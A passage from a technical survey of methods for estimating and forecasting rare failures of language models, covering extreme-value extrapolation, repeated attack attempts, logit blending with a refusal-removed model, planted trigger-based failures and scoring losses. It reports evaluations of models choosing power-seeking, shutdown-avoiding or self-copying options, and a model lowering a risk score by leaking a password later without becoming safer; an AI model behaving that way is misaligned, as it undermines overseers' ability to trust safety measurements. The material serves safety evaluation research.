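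Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so one can train a network by lowering the estimate directly. Wu and colleagues tried this in one small experiment, training an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 with 256 updates. It worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with comparable computation. One possible reason is that the guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights. Another is that cumulant propagation's errors are systematic and can add up over many updates, while the errors in ordinary training are random and tend to cancel. The paper also cites 2022 work by Fischer and others, who trained small image classifiers in a similar way, mainly using means and covariances.

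For larger trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part that training selected, plus a random remainder. The calculation would handle the structure explicitly and apply the presumption of independence only to the remainder. Finding the structure would probably require a record of how training changed the weights, which a developer could keep but an outside tester would rarely have. Wu and colleagues leave the details to later work.

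More broadly, they hope that, given such a record, a calculation from the weights could match any other method of estimation, including sampling. They argue that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. They call this conjecture bold. One surprising consequence would be that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a game. The evidence so far comes from wide, shallow networks, and they say they don't know whether the conjecture holds even for random networks that are very deep or narrow.

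Cumulant propagation also requires the exact cumulants of the input distribution. These are easy to compute for independent normal numbers, but a developer has only examples of the messages that people send to a language model. Cumulants estimated from those examples would not reflect any kind of message too rare to appear among them.

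## Forecasting deployment from a smaller sample

A developer can estimate the probability of a failure for each query in a test, but those estimates don't cover the queries users will send after release. Users will send far more queries than the test contains, and some will be more likely to cause the failure than any in the test. Forecasting methods measure how risk grows with the number of queries in a small sample and assume that the trend continues.

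### The largest of many draws

Extreme value theory is the part of statistics that deals with the largest of many random numbers. Its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. It concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum settles into a fixed shape, that shape must belong to one of three families.

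| Limiting shape | Example of the draws | Effect of ten times as many draws on the typical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exponential, with mean 1 | Adds about 2.3 |
| Fréchet | Exceeds x with probability 1/x | Multiplies it by 10 |
| Weibull | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Makes its gap below 1 ten times smaller |

The exponential case takes one line to derive. A draw exceeds $\ln n + x$ with probability $e^{-x}/n$, so all $n$ draws stay below that level with probability

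$$\left(1-\frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-e^{-x}},$$

which is the Gumbel distribution.

For some distributions, the largest value in a sample does not approach a limiting distribution as the sample grows, even after rescaling. For example, if each draw is the number of heads before the first tail in a series of coin flips, the maximum is always a whole number, and no rescaling smooths out the steps. Some distributions with extremely heavy tails also have no limit.

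Even when a limit exists, it can be of little use, because forecasting the maximum requires knowing the far tail of the distribution being sampled. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the theorem, gives the example of human height. Heights follow a normal curve within two or three standard deviations of the average, but extending that curve to the whole human population underestimates how tall the tallest people are.

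### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, apply this theory to per-query probabilities. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the per-query probability $p$ for each of $m$ evaluation queries.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
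3. Rank the scores and give the $i$-th highest a tail fraction of about $i/m$, which estimates the share of all queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log(\text{tail fraction}) = a\psi + b$, to the ten highest scores.
5. Find the score at which the line reaches a tail fraction of $1/n$, which is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability. (Jones and colleagues print $b$ with the wrong sign in this formula.)

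The line comes from the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly exponential, so the logarithm of the tail is nearly a straight line. In terms of $p$, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor.

The argument for expecting a Gumbel tail is loose. Jones and colleagues compare drawing more queries with training a model for longer, which lowers its average error along a power law, and note that many distributions have Gumbel maxima. The line can fail over a long extrapolation even when the maxima tend to a Gumbel shape, although they argue that it holds. Normally distributed numbers have Gumbel maxima, but their tail is curved. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds 0.76 standard deviations, and the next three tenfold steps add only 0.63, 0.55 and 0.49. A line through the first two points puts the one-in-a-million level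 at 5.4 standard deviations, which a normally distributed number exceeds only about once in 27 million draws.

The baseline method in their experiments fits a normal distribution to all the scores, and a normal distribution also has Gumbel maxima. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer either method, so the choice has to rest on experiments.

They use the line to make three forecasts. Its value at $n$ is the worst-query risk. The point where it crosses a chosen threshold gives the behavior frequency, the share of queries above that threshold. They estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ answers, by simulating a deployment. The simulation uses the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the line for the most dangerous one in $m$ queries.

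### A worked example

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The largest per-query probability is $10^{-3}$, the tenth largest is $10^{-5}$, and the eight in between lie on the line that joins them. The tenth largest marks the top 1% of queries and the largest marks the top 0.1%, so this tenfold step shrinks the size of the exponent from 5 to 3, which multiplies it by 0.6. Going from 1,000 queries to a million takes three more tenfold steps, and the forecast multiplies by 0.6 for each, giving $3 \times 0.6^3 = 0.648$. The forecast for the largest per-query probability among a million queries is therefore $10^{-0.648}$, or about 0.22.

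Now suppose the tenth largest is $10^{-4}$ instead. The factor becomes 0.75, and the forecast falls to about 0.05.

| | Tenth largest is $10^{-5}$ | Tenth largest is $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query among 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Worst query among 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Worst query among a million | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Queries with a probability above 0.1 | One in 140,000 | One in 6.6 million |
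| Aggregate risk over a million queries | Above 99% | Above 99% |

The second model has a lower forecast, even though nine of its ten riskiest test queries are more dangerous than the first model's. The forecast depends on how steeply the scores rise at the top, and a higher tenth score makes the rise gentler.

The behavior frequency differs by a factor of almost 50 between the two columns, while the worst-query forecasts for a million queries differ by a factor of four and the aggregate risk hardly changes. In the first case, the line implies eight or nine failures among a million answers, most of them from queries that fail less than one time in ten. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing a failure.

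Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the fitted line can vary considerably by chance. Across test sets, the gap between the first and tenth scores has a standard deviation of 44% of its average, and a line fitted to all ten points varies about as much. In the first case, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 0.22 to 0.05 if the slope were 44% lower, or rise to 0.47 if it were 44% higher.

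The line is also too steep on average. On a straight tail, the gap between the first and tenth scores is on average 23% larger than the line-fitting assumes, because the top score usually lies further out than its assigned tail fraction implies. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this pushes forecasts upward when the method uses ten points, and that a different choice of tail fractions would remove the bias. Removing the scatter requires more queries.

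### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested misuse with 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In a second set of experiments, the queries were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. Here the researchers tested whether the model would choose the misaligned option in a two-way question about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

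The table converts the reported average errors from base-10 logarithms into factors. An error of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query (one specific sentence) | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency (keyword) | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (one specific sentence) | 19 | 330 |
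| Misaligned choice, worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice, behavior frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The line's forecasts were more accurate than the normal curve's on every row, and far more accurate for behavior frequency. They were also less often too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. In the first row, the line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

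An average error of a factor of 47 is less serious than it sounds, because it covers outcomes with probabilities from around $10^{-40}$ to nearly 1, and an error of that size at $10^{-30}$ has no practical consequence. The average absolute error, below 0.02, is no more useful, because almost any forecast of a tiny probability is within 0.02 of the truth. Neither figure isolates the cases that matter to a developer, where the model looks safe in testing but is unsafe in deployment.

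Two other results come closer to doing so. For behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues made forecasts only when fewer than one query in $m$ crossed the threshold, and the typical error was still only a factor of 6. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets cut the error to a factor of about 2.4. A tester with one test set can't do that, but the improvement suggests that much of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the test set.

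In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 whole answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. When the worst probability rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in the deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. But 500 answers can't measure a probability much below 0.2%, so this experiment shows that the method works for fairly common failures but doesn't test it on rare ones.

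The forecasts can also guide a search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. Accuracy was 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

The longest worst-query forecast went from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three orders of magnitude. Aggregate-risk forecasts went from 1,000 to 500,000, but the larger deployments reused the same 100,000 queries, so they couldn't contain anything rarer than one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion spans more than six orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the fitted line over even half that distance with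 rare whole-answer failures.

### Replacing the fixed sentence

Most of these experiments score a query by the probability of one fixed sentence, which can miss the most dangerous queries. A query that elicits the exact sentence scores higher than one that elicits a more dangerous answer in a different order. An accurate forecast of the sentence's probability can therefore still leave the risk of real harm unknown.

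Angell and colleagues propose replacing this score with their reweighted estimate of the probability of any harmful answer, which takes little enough compute to apply to many wordings of the same request. They had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing the meaning or using jailbreak tricks.

For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.19 with the rewording that had the highest estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates were $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ and 0.28. The low values are uncertain because no reference probability is that low, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. But a direct check supports the general result. Angell and colleagues used plain sampling to draw 100 answers to each of 100 requests,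 then counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A low probability of the behavior on a benchmark's exact wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also low for other wordings of the same request. An input distribution has to include the different ways people phrase requests, because much of the dangerous tail may consist of ordinary requests that happen to be worded in a way that triggers the behavior.

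They then tried to forecast risk on unseen queries. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, put 30% in an evaluation set and kept 70% as the deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with a per-query probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts matched the deployment set well, but the test was easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Each request also had 25 rewordings, which were split at random between the two sets, so the deployment queries were almost certainly all new phrasings of requests already in the evaluation set. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same set would have made the test harder.

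The formula also can't extrapolate, because it uses the measured distribution directly, without fitting a line. Above the highest evaluation probability, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast is zero for any $n$. Forecasting a much larger deployment would mean fitting the line of Jones and colleagues to these estimates, which Angell and colleagues suggest but do not try. One difficulty is that the line is fitted to only the ten highest values, and the highest of many noisy estimates are often high because of their errors.

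### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. But researchers found a much slower decline when they averaged over many requests. The negative logarithm of the average success rate after $k$ attempts followed a power law, $ak^{-b}$.

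*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how per-query probabilities are spread near zero. If every request has $p = 0.05$, about 0.6% of them have still not produced the behavior after 99 attempts, and practically none after 999. If $p$ is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that has not produced it after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, which is 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. Requests with high $p$ tend to produce the behavior early, so those that remain increasingly have tiny probabilities.

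More generally, suppose the density of $p$ near zero is $Cp^{b-1}$. For large $k$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, and the average surviving share is about

$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. When nearly every request has fallen, the negative logarithm of the average success rate is approximately the surviving share, so this is the observed power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the number of attempts implies a density of this form near zero.

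Their data fit the explanation. On 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the curve for each problem or request was exponential, while the averages for most models followed power laws. The exception was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Attackers got it to comply with every harmful request within the sampling budget, which left no group of very resistant requests, and its average fell faster than any power law.

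Schaeffer and colleagues use this link to forecast the success rate for any number of attempts. Many requests never succeed in the available samples, so their exact probabilities are unknown, but they can be counted. The method fits a distribution of $p$ that puts the observed share of requests in this lowest-probability group, then calculates the success rate from that distribution. On artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth that of a line fitted to the success curve. It needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.

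This forecast and the one for the worst query depend on opposite ends of the same distribution. The number of requests that are still unsuccessful after repeated attempts depends on how many have probabilities near zero, while the worst query among a million depends on the few with the highest probabilities. A good fit at one end is therefore no evidence about the other. The fit at the low end is also limited because $k$ attempts mostly reveal probabilities of around $1/k$ or more. Even if a power law holds up to 10,000 attempts, the remaining requests could have probabilities of $10^{-6}$ or exactly zero. If they are exactly zero, the curve would flatten because further attempts would never succeed.

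### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

Pernice and Aranguri, in a 2026 post titled *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, keep the query fixed and extrapolate between models. They start with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it without the internal direction that produces refusals. At every token, they run both models and blend the logits:

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{altered}}.$$

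The blended model is the original model at $\alpha = 1$ and the altered one at $\alpha = 0$. The program lowers $\alpha$ from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until the blended model complies with the harmful request at least half the time. It then raises $\alpha$ back toward 1, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stops when none of them comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$.

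The evidence for a straight line comes from plots for individual requests, but a simple case shows why it might hold. Suppose the model's first token decides whether it complies, with even odds in the altered model and odds of one in a million in the original. Blending the logits makes the logarithm of the odds exactly linear in $\alpha$, so halfway between the models the odds are one in a thousand. Odds and probability are nearly equal when both are small but diverge as compliance becomes common, which fits Pernice and Aranguri's decision to leave out rates of 50% or more.

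The same reasoning shows how the line can fail. Suppose one way of complying has probability $1/2$ in the altered model and $10^{-8}$ in the original, while a second way has probability $10^{-5}$ in both. With 100 answers per step, the tester sees only the first way, because the second is too rare to appear at any $\alpha$. Extending the line therefore gives an estimate of $10^{-8}$, a thousand times below the true probability.

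The test of the method used 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Requests with no compliant answer in 100 tries were kept and split into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 tries. Each method was scored on the chance that it gives a request from the complying group a higher estimate than one from the other group. The new method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

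That result shows how well the estimator sorts requests, but it is little evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because an estimator that made every probability 1,000 times too high would sort the requests equally well. The saving is also measured in answers. Each blended answer requires running two models, so the saving in computing power is probably closer to 15-fold. The reference of 100,000 answers can't verify probabilities much below $10^{-5}$.

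The method also beat importance sampling, but only a simple version that drew every answer from the altered model. That version left out the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable, so the result doesn't show that the new method would beat theirs. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line may not hold in other settings and that the method needs a second model in which the behavior is common. They suggest but don't test applying the method to whole testing pipelines, such as an automated search for jailbreaks that either succeeds or fails.

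### When a rare kind of query breaks the line

All these forecasts assume that the unmeasured part of the tail continues the measured part. An invented mixture of queries shows what happens when that assumption fails. Among 1,000 test queries, the largest per-query probability is $10^{-8}$, the tenth largest is $10^{-10}$, and the eight between them lie exactly on the line connecting the two. The forecast probability for the worst query among a million is $8 \times 10^{-5}$, and the forecast aggregate risk is about 0.04%.

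But one query in 50,000 is different, perhaps in a rare language or an unusual file format, and the model fails on it half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these. A million deployed queries contain about 20, which cause about ten failures. At least one failure is therefore almost certain, although it seemed very unlikely, and the worst-query forecast is more than 6,000 times too low.

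A better curve would not help, because the points already fit the line perfectly and none of them comes from the second kind of query. Without the assumption, the test shows only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of queries have a per-query probability above the highest one measured (by the rule of three). In a deployment of a million queries, up to 3,000 could still be above that value, with probabilities as high as 1.

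Real prompts seem to cause similar trouble. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the line on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. A rare kind of prompt or a tail that curves upward could explain the low forecasts.

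Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were more often too high than too low. One plausible reason is that one model, following one instruction, wrote all 100,000 queries for each substance, so the queries were probably much more alike than real users' messages. If so, the forecasts' error rates are too low for a deployed chatbot, even before its users change.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error of the line's forecast. In their main language experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast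 error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen before.

A forecast can also become more accurate because the model becomes more dangerous. In a version of the training without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's risk, and with this method the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. A gentler version, which barely changed the model, cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

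Training on a risk score can also teach the model to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none. However, they tested only kinds of prompt included in the training. A developer must already have examples of a rare kind of query to straighten the tail for it.

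## Checking an estimate that cannot be measured directly

An evaluator who puts a failure's probability at $10^{-8}$ can't run the model enough times to confirm it. The evidence has to come from tests of the estimator, and each test detects some faults and misses others. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute, since an estimator that fails them needs no further testing.

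### Failures common enough to count

The check that takes the least compute is to estimate the probabilities of similar behaviors that plain sampling can also measure, then compare the results. For example, a million runs give the probability of a one-in-10,000 behavior to within about 10%. Wu and Hilton tuned their two input searches, ITGIS and MHIS, on behaviors like this. For each model and input distribution, they tried nine temperatures on 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ and kept the best temperature. Parulekar and Liu used the same probability range to choose the prior and the type of random move for GA-AMLS, their method of splitting among activations.

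This check exposes programming mistakes, wrongly calculated weights and large consistent errors, but it can't show how the error changes as the behavior gets rarer. Parulekar and Liu's results show how large that change can be. The table gives average losses for GA-AMLS and for QLD, which recombines parts of activations. The loss is a penalty for error, explained later in this section. The common tokens have reference probabilities above $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$, and the rarest have ones between about $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$.

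| Model | QLD, common tokens | GA-AMLS, common tokens | QLD, rarest tokens | GA-AMLS, rarest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 14.4 | 13.3 | 138.6 | 18.2 |
| Two layers | 14.9 | 89.2 | 108.0 | 18.5 |
| Four layers | 9.9 | 30.7 | 95.3 | 18.6 |

For the two larger models, a tester who checked only the common tokens would have preferred QLD, but QLD's losses on the rarest tokens were five to six times those of GA-AMLS.

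Testing at several probabilities, such as $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, is safer because it shows whether the ratio of estimate to reference drifts. A steady drift will probably continue at lower probabilities. A stable ratio is encouraging only for failures that arise in the same way as the more common ones tested. A failure that depends on a secret password may have no more common version to test.

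### Repeated runs and effective sample size

The next check is to rerun the estimator with new random numbers. Large differences between runs show that the estimate is noisy, which a single run cannot show. Every random step should be redone, including the choice of settings and the sample of activations. Otherwise the spread between runs will understate the noise.

Repeating an estimate can't reveal an error that all the runs share. Parulekar and Liu ran QLD five times on each of 264 tokens. The typical standard deviation between runs was at most about 10%, but the estimates were often wrong by a factor of ten or more.

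A handful of runs can also fail to show how much an estimator varies. Suppose it returns almost zero in 95% of runs and 20 times the true value in the other 5%. The estimator is nearly unbiased, but there is a 77% chance that five runs will all return almost zero. Weighted Ensemble's estimates seem to be skewed in this way, so such a method needs dozens of runs.

An importance-sampling estimate may also depend on very few samples. If the failing samples have weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, their effective sample size is

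$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals $k$. If one of 1,000 failing samples has half the total weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, it is only about 4. A low value is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, but a high value is weak evidence that the estimate is sound, because the calculation leaves out failures that were never sampled. The proposal that missed all the all-B failures would have an effective sample size of 349, although its estimate was a thousand times too low.

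An evaluator should calculate the effective sample size from failing samples only. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story test, Weighted Ensemble with random bins had the highest effective sample size of any method, 4,085, although 91% of its estimates were zero. Only about 14 of its 14,336 answers per run were toxic, so the effective sample size must have been calculated from the weights of all the answers. With splitting methods, it also helps to count the separate prefixes that the failures came from.

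### Methods that go wrong in different ways

Two estimators that tend to err in opposite directions make a better check than two versions of the same method. An input search usually underestimates the probability when it misses failures, while QLD usually overestimates it. If the two roughly agree, the true value is probably close. If the search gives $10^{-9}$ and QLD gives $10^{-6}$, at least one is badly wrong, so the tester can't rely on either. An unbiased search can also settle some disagreements, because it gives a statistical lower bound that rules out any estimate far below it.

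Agreement between estimates is much weaker evidence of accuracy when the methods share a flaw. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cutoff and reused their samples. The estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the altered model differed by only 7%, but both were about 60% too low. Both methods had pushed their samples toward the original, stricter definition, so they missed many of the milder stories that counted as toxic under the lower cutoff.

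### Planting a known failure

If every method misses the same kind of failure, comparing them won't reveal it. The evaluator can test for such gaps by planting a rare failure with a known probability:

1. Choose a trigger whose probability under the input distribution is easy to calculate. In random hexadecimal strings, a particular ending of five characters has probability $16^{-5}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$.
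2. Train a copy of the model to misbehave when it sees the trigger.
3. Put the trigger into ordinary inputs and use plain sampling to measure how often the copy misbehaves. If it does so 80% of the time, the planted failure has a probability of about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know the trigger to run the estimator on the original and the copy. The second estimate should be higher by about that amount.

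Step 3 also has to cover near misses. Endings with exactly one wrong character are 75 times as common as the trigger, so a copy that misbehaves on 1% of them has nearly twice the intended failure probability.

The planted behavior has to be in the model's weights. If a program outside the model replaced one answer in a million with a harmful one, the activations and gradients would contain no trace of it, and the test would check only the counting and the judge. Planting is sometimes unnecessary. For the small collision network that Webb and colleagues tested, formal verification had already shown which cases could fail.

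Testing an estimator on planted failures can reveal that its search can't reach certain failures, but it doesn't show that natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones. Training a trigger into a model may make it unusually easy to find with gradient-based search. If an estimator finds 20 planted failures out of 20, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 86% of failures planted the same way. The result is much weaker evidence about failures that arose by accident or that someone deliberately hid.

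### Scoring estimates across many orders of magnitude

When reference probabilities are available, comparing estimators requires a score. Squared error would again depend almost entirely on the most common failures, because an estimate of zero has a squared error 100 million times as large when the reference probability is $10^{-5}$ as when it is $10^{-9}$.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, it is

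$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The loss is zero when $q = p$ and depends only on the ratio $p/q$, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. It penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$, and a tenfold overestimate gives $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. For thousandfold errors, the losses are 992 and 5.9.

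It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a tester who is unsure of a probability does best on average by reporting its expected value. Suppose a token's probability is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. Reporting the expected value, about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error between logarithms, which Wu and Hilton report as a second score, lacks this property. Under that score, the best estimate is $10^{-7}$, which would understate the expected number of failures in deployment by a factor of 50.

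### Zero estimates and the fitted correction

If $q = 0$, then $p/q$ is infinite, so a single zero makes a method's average loss infinite no matter how good its other estimates are. Both input searches often return zeros for rare tokens. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replace every estimate $x$ with

$$a x^c + b,$$

and choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to make the loss as small as possible. The constant $b$ turns zeros into small positive numbers. They fit the formula separately for each method and input distribution. To avoid overfitting, they score each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

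Besides removing zeros, the correction can make inaccurate estimates score well. If a method's estimates were always 100 times too high, the fit would set $a$ to 0.01 and the method would get a perfect score. If a search returned zero only for tokens with probabilities around $10^{-8}$, the fit would set $b$ near $10^{-8}$ and turn those zeros into good estimates. The corrected score therefore measures how much information the estimates contain about the true probabilities, rather than how accurate the estimates are.

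Parulekar and Liu point out that fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator doesn't have for a real rare failure. The evaluator could fit the constants on more common behaviors, but this would probably work poorly, at least for QLD, because its overestimates get worse as tokens get rarer.

### A loss that allows zeros

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores called the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. In the same notation as before, the loss for one token is

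$$B_\varepsilon(p, q) = \int_p^q (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The integral moves from the true probability to the estimate. At each point $t$ along the way, it adds the distance from the truth multiplied by a price, $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$, which is highest near zero. The score for a whole set of tokens is the average of $p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}B_\varepsilon(p,q)$. An evaluator has to choose three parameters:

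- $\alpha$ sets how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. At 1.5 they cost the same, and above 1.5 underestimates cost more.
- $\varepsilon$ is a small floor that keeps the price finite at zero. The authors suggest a default of 1% of the smallest true probability divided by the largest error factor of interest.
- $\gamma$ gives extra weight to rare tokens. At 0 the same relative error counts about equally at every probability, and at 1 a token that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

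With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$, setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and 0 gives half the squared error, apart from the weighting. The losses below use the formula without the floor or the extra weight.

| $\alpha$ | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | 1,000 times too low | 1,000 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 992 | 5.9 |
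| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | 499,000 | 0.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an $\alpha$ of 1.5 for neutral benchmarking, about 2 for product safety, and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The last range seems too high for comparing methods. At $\alpha = 3$, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is the penalty for an estimate of half the true value. A method that returned a probability of 1 for every token would therefore score better than most real estimators.

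Without the correction, an estimate of zero receives about the same penalty as an estimate of $\varepsilon$. With the value of $\varepsilon$ used at $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalty is about 30 for a token with probability $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 for a token with probability $10^{-5}$. The score of any method that often returns zero therefore depends heavily on $\varepsilon$.

### Why two papers rank the methods differently

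Wu and Hilton found that both input searches beat QLD. Parulekar and Liu used the same models and input distributions and found that both activation methods beat the input searches. The table shows average losses across the eight distributions. The last column shows the loss from giving every token the same estimate. Its first three values come from Wu and Hilton, and the others are approximate calculations.

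| Score and model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito, corrected, one layer | 1.55 | 1.37 | 1.70 | not tested | 2.49 |
| Itakura–Saito, corrected, two layers | 1.65 | 1.70 | 2.09 | not tested | 2.59 |
| Itakura–Saito, corrected, four layers | 1.48 | 1.92 | 2.16 | not tested | 2.62 |
| SPB, $\alpha = 1.5$, one layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 | 5 |
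| SPB, $\alpha = 1.5$, two layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 | 5 |
| SPB, $\alpha = 1.5$, four layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 | 5 |
| SPB, $\alpha = 2$, one layer | 312,000 | 84,000 | 8 | 670 | 2.5 |
| SPB, $\alpha = 2$, two layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 | 2.5 |
| SPB, $\alpha = 2$, four layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 | 2.5 |

Wu and Hilton found the same ranking of methods with the Itakura–Saito loss and with squared logarithmic error, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the disagreement. On a logarithmic scale, typical errors on the four-layer model after correction were a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for a constant.

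Most of the difference probably comes from zeros and near-zeros. The correction replaces them with a sensible small number, so they add little to the loss. Without it, a single zero for a token with probability $10^{-5}$ has a loss of about 30 million at $\alpha = 2$, which adds about 15,000 to the average over about 2,000 tokens. A few dozen such zeros would be enough to produce the whole loss of either search. Parulekar and Liu also fixed the error in the QLD code, which may account for a smaller part of the difference.

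The two activation methods swap ranks because setting $\alpha = 2$ penalizes QLD's overestimates lightly and GA-AMLS's occasional severe underestimates heavily. At $\alpha = 1.5$, where the direction of the error doesn't matter, GA-AMLS is clearly better than QLD on two models and about as good on the third. When Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the ranking of these two methods hardly changed, but the rank of the input searches relative to them did change at the largest values of $\varepsilon$.

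QLD's averages at $\alpha = 2$ also depend on very few tokens. Most of its loss on the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal strings, where the loss averaged about 14,600. A single zero estimate for a token with probability $10^{-6}$ would produce that average, so QLD probably returns zero occasionally.

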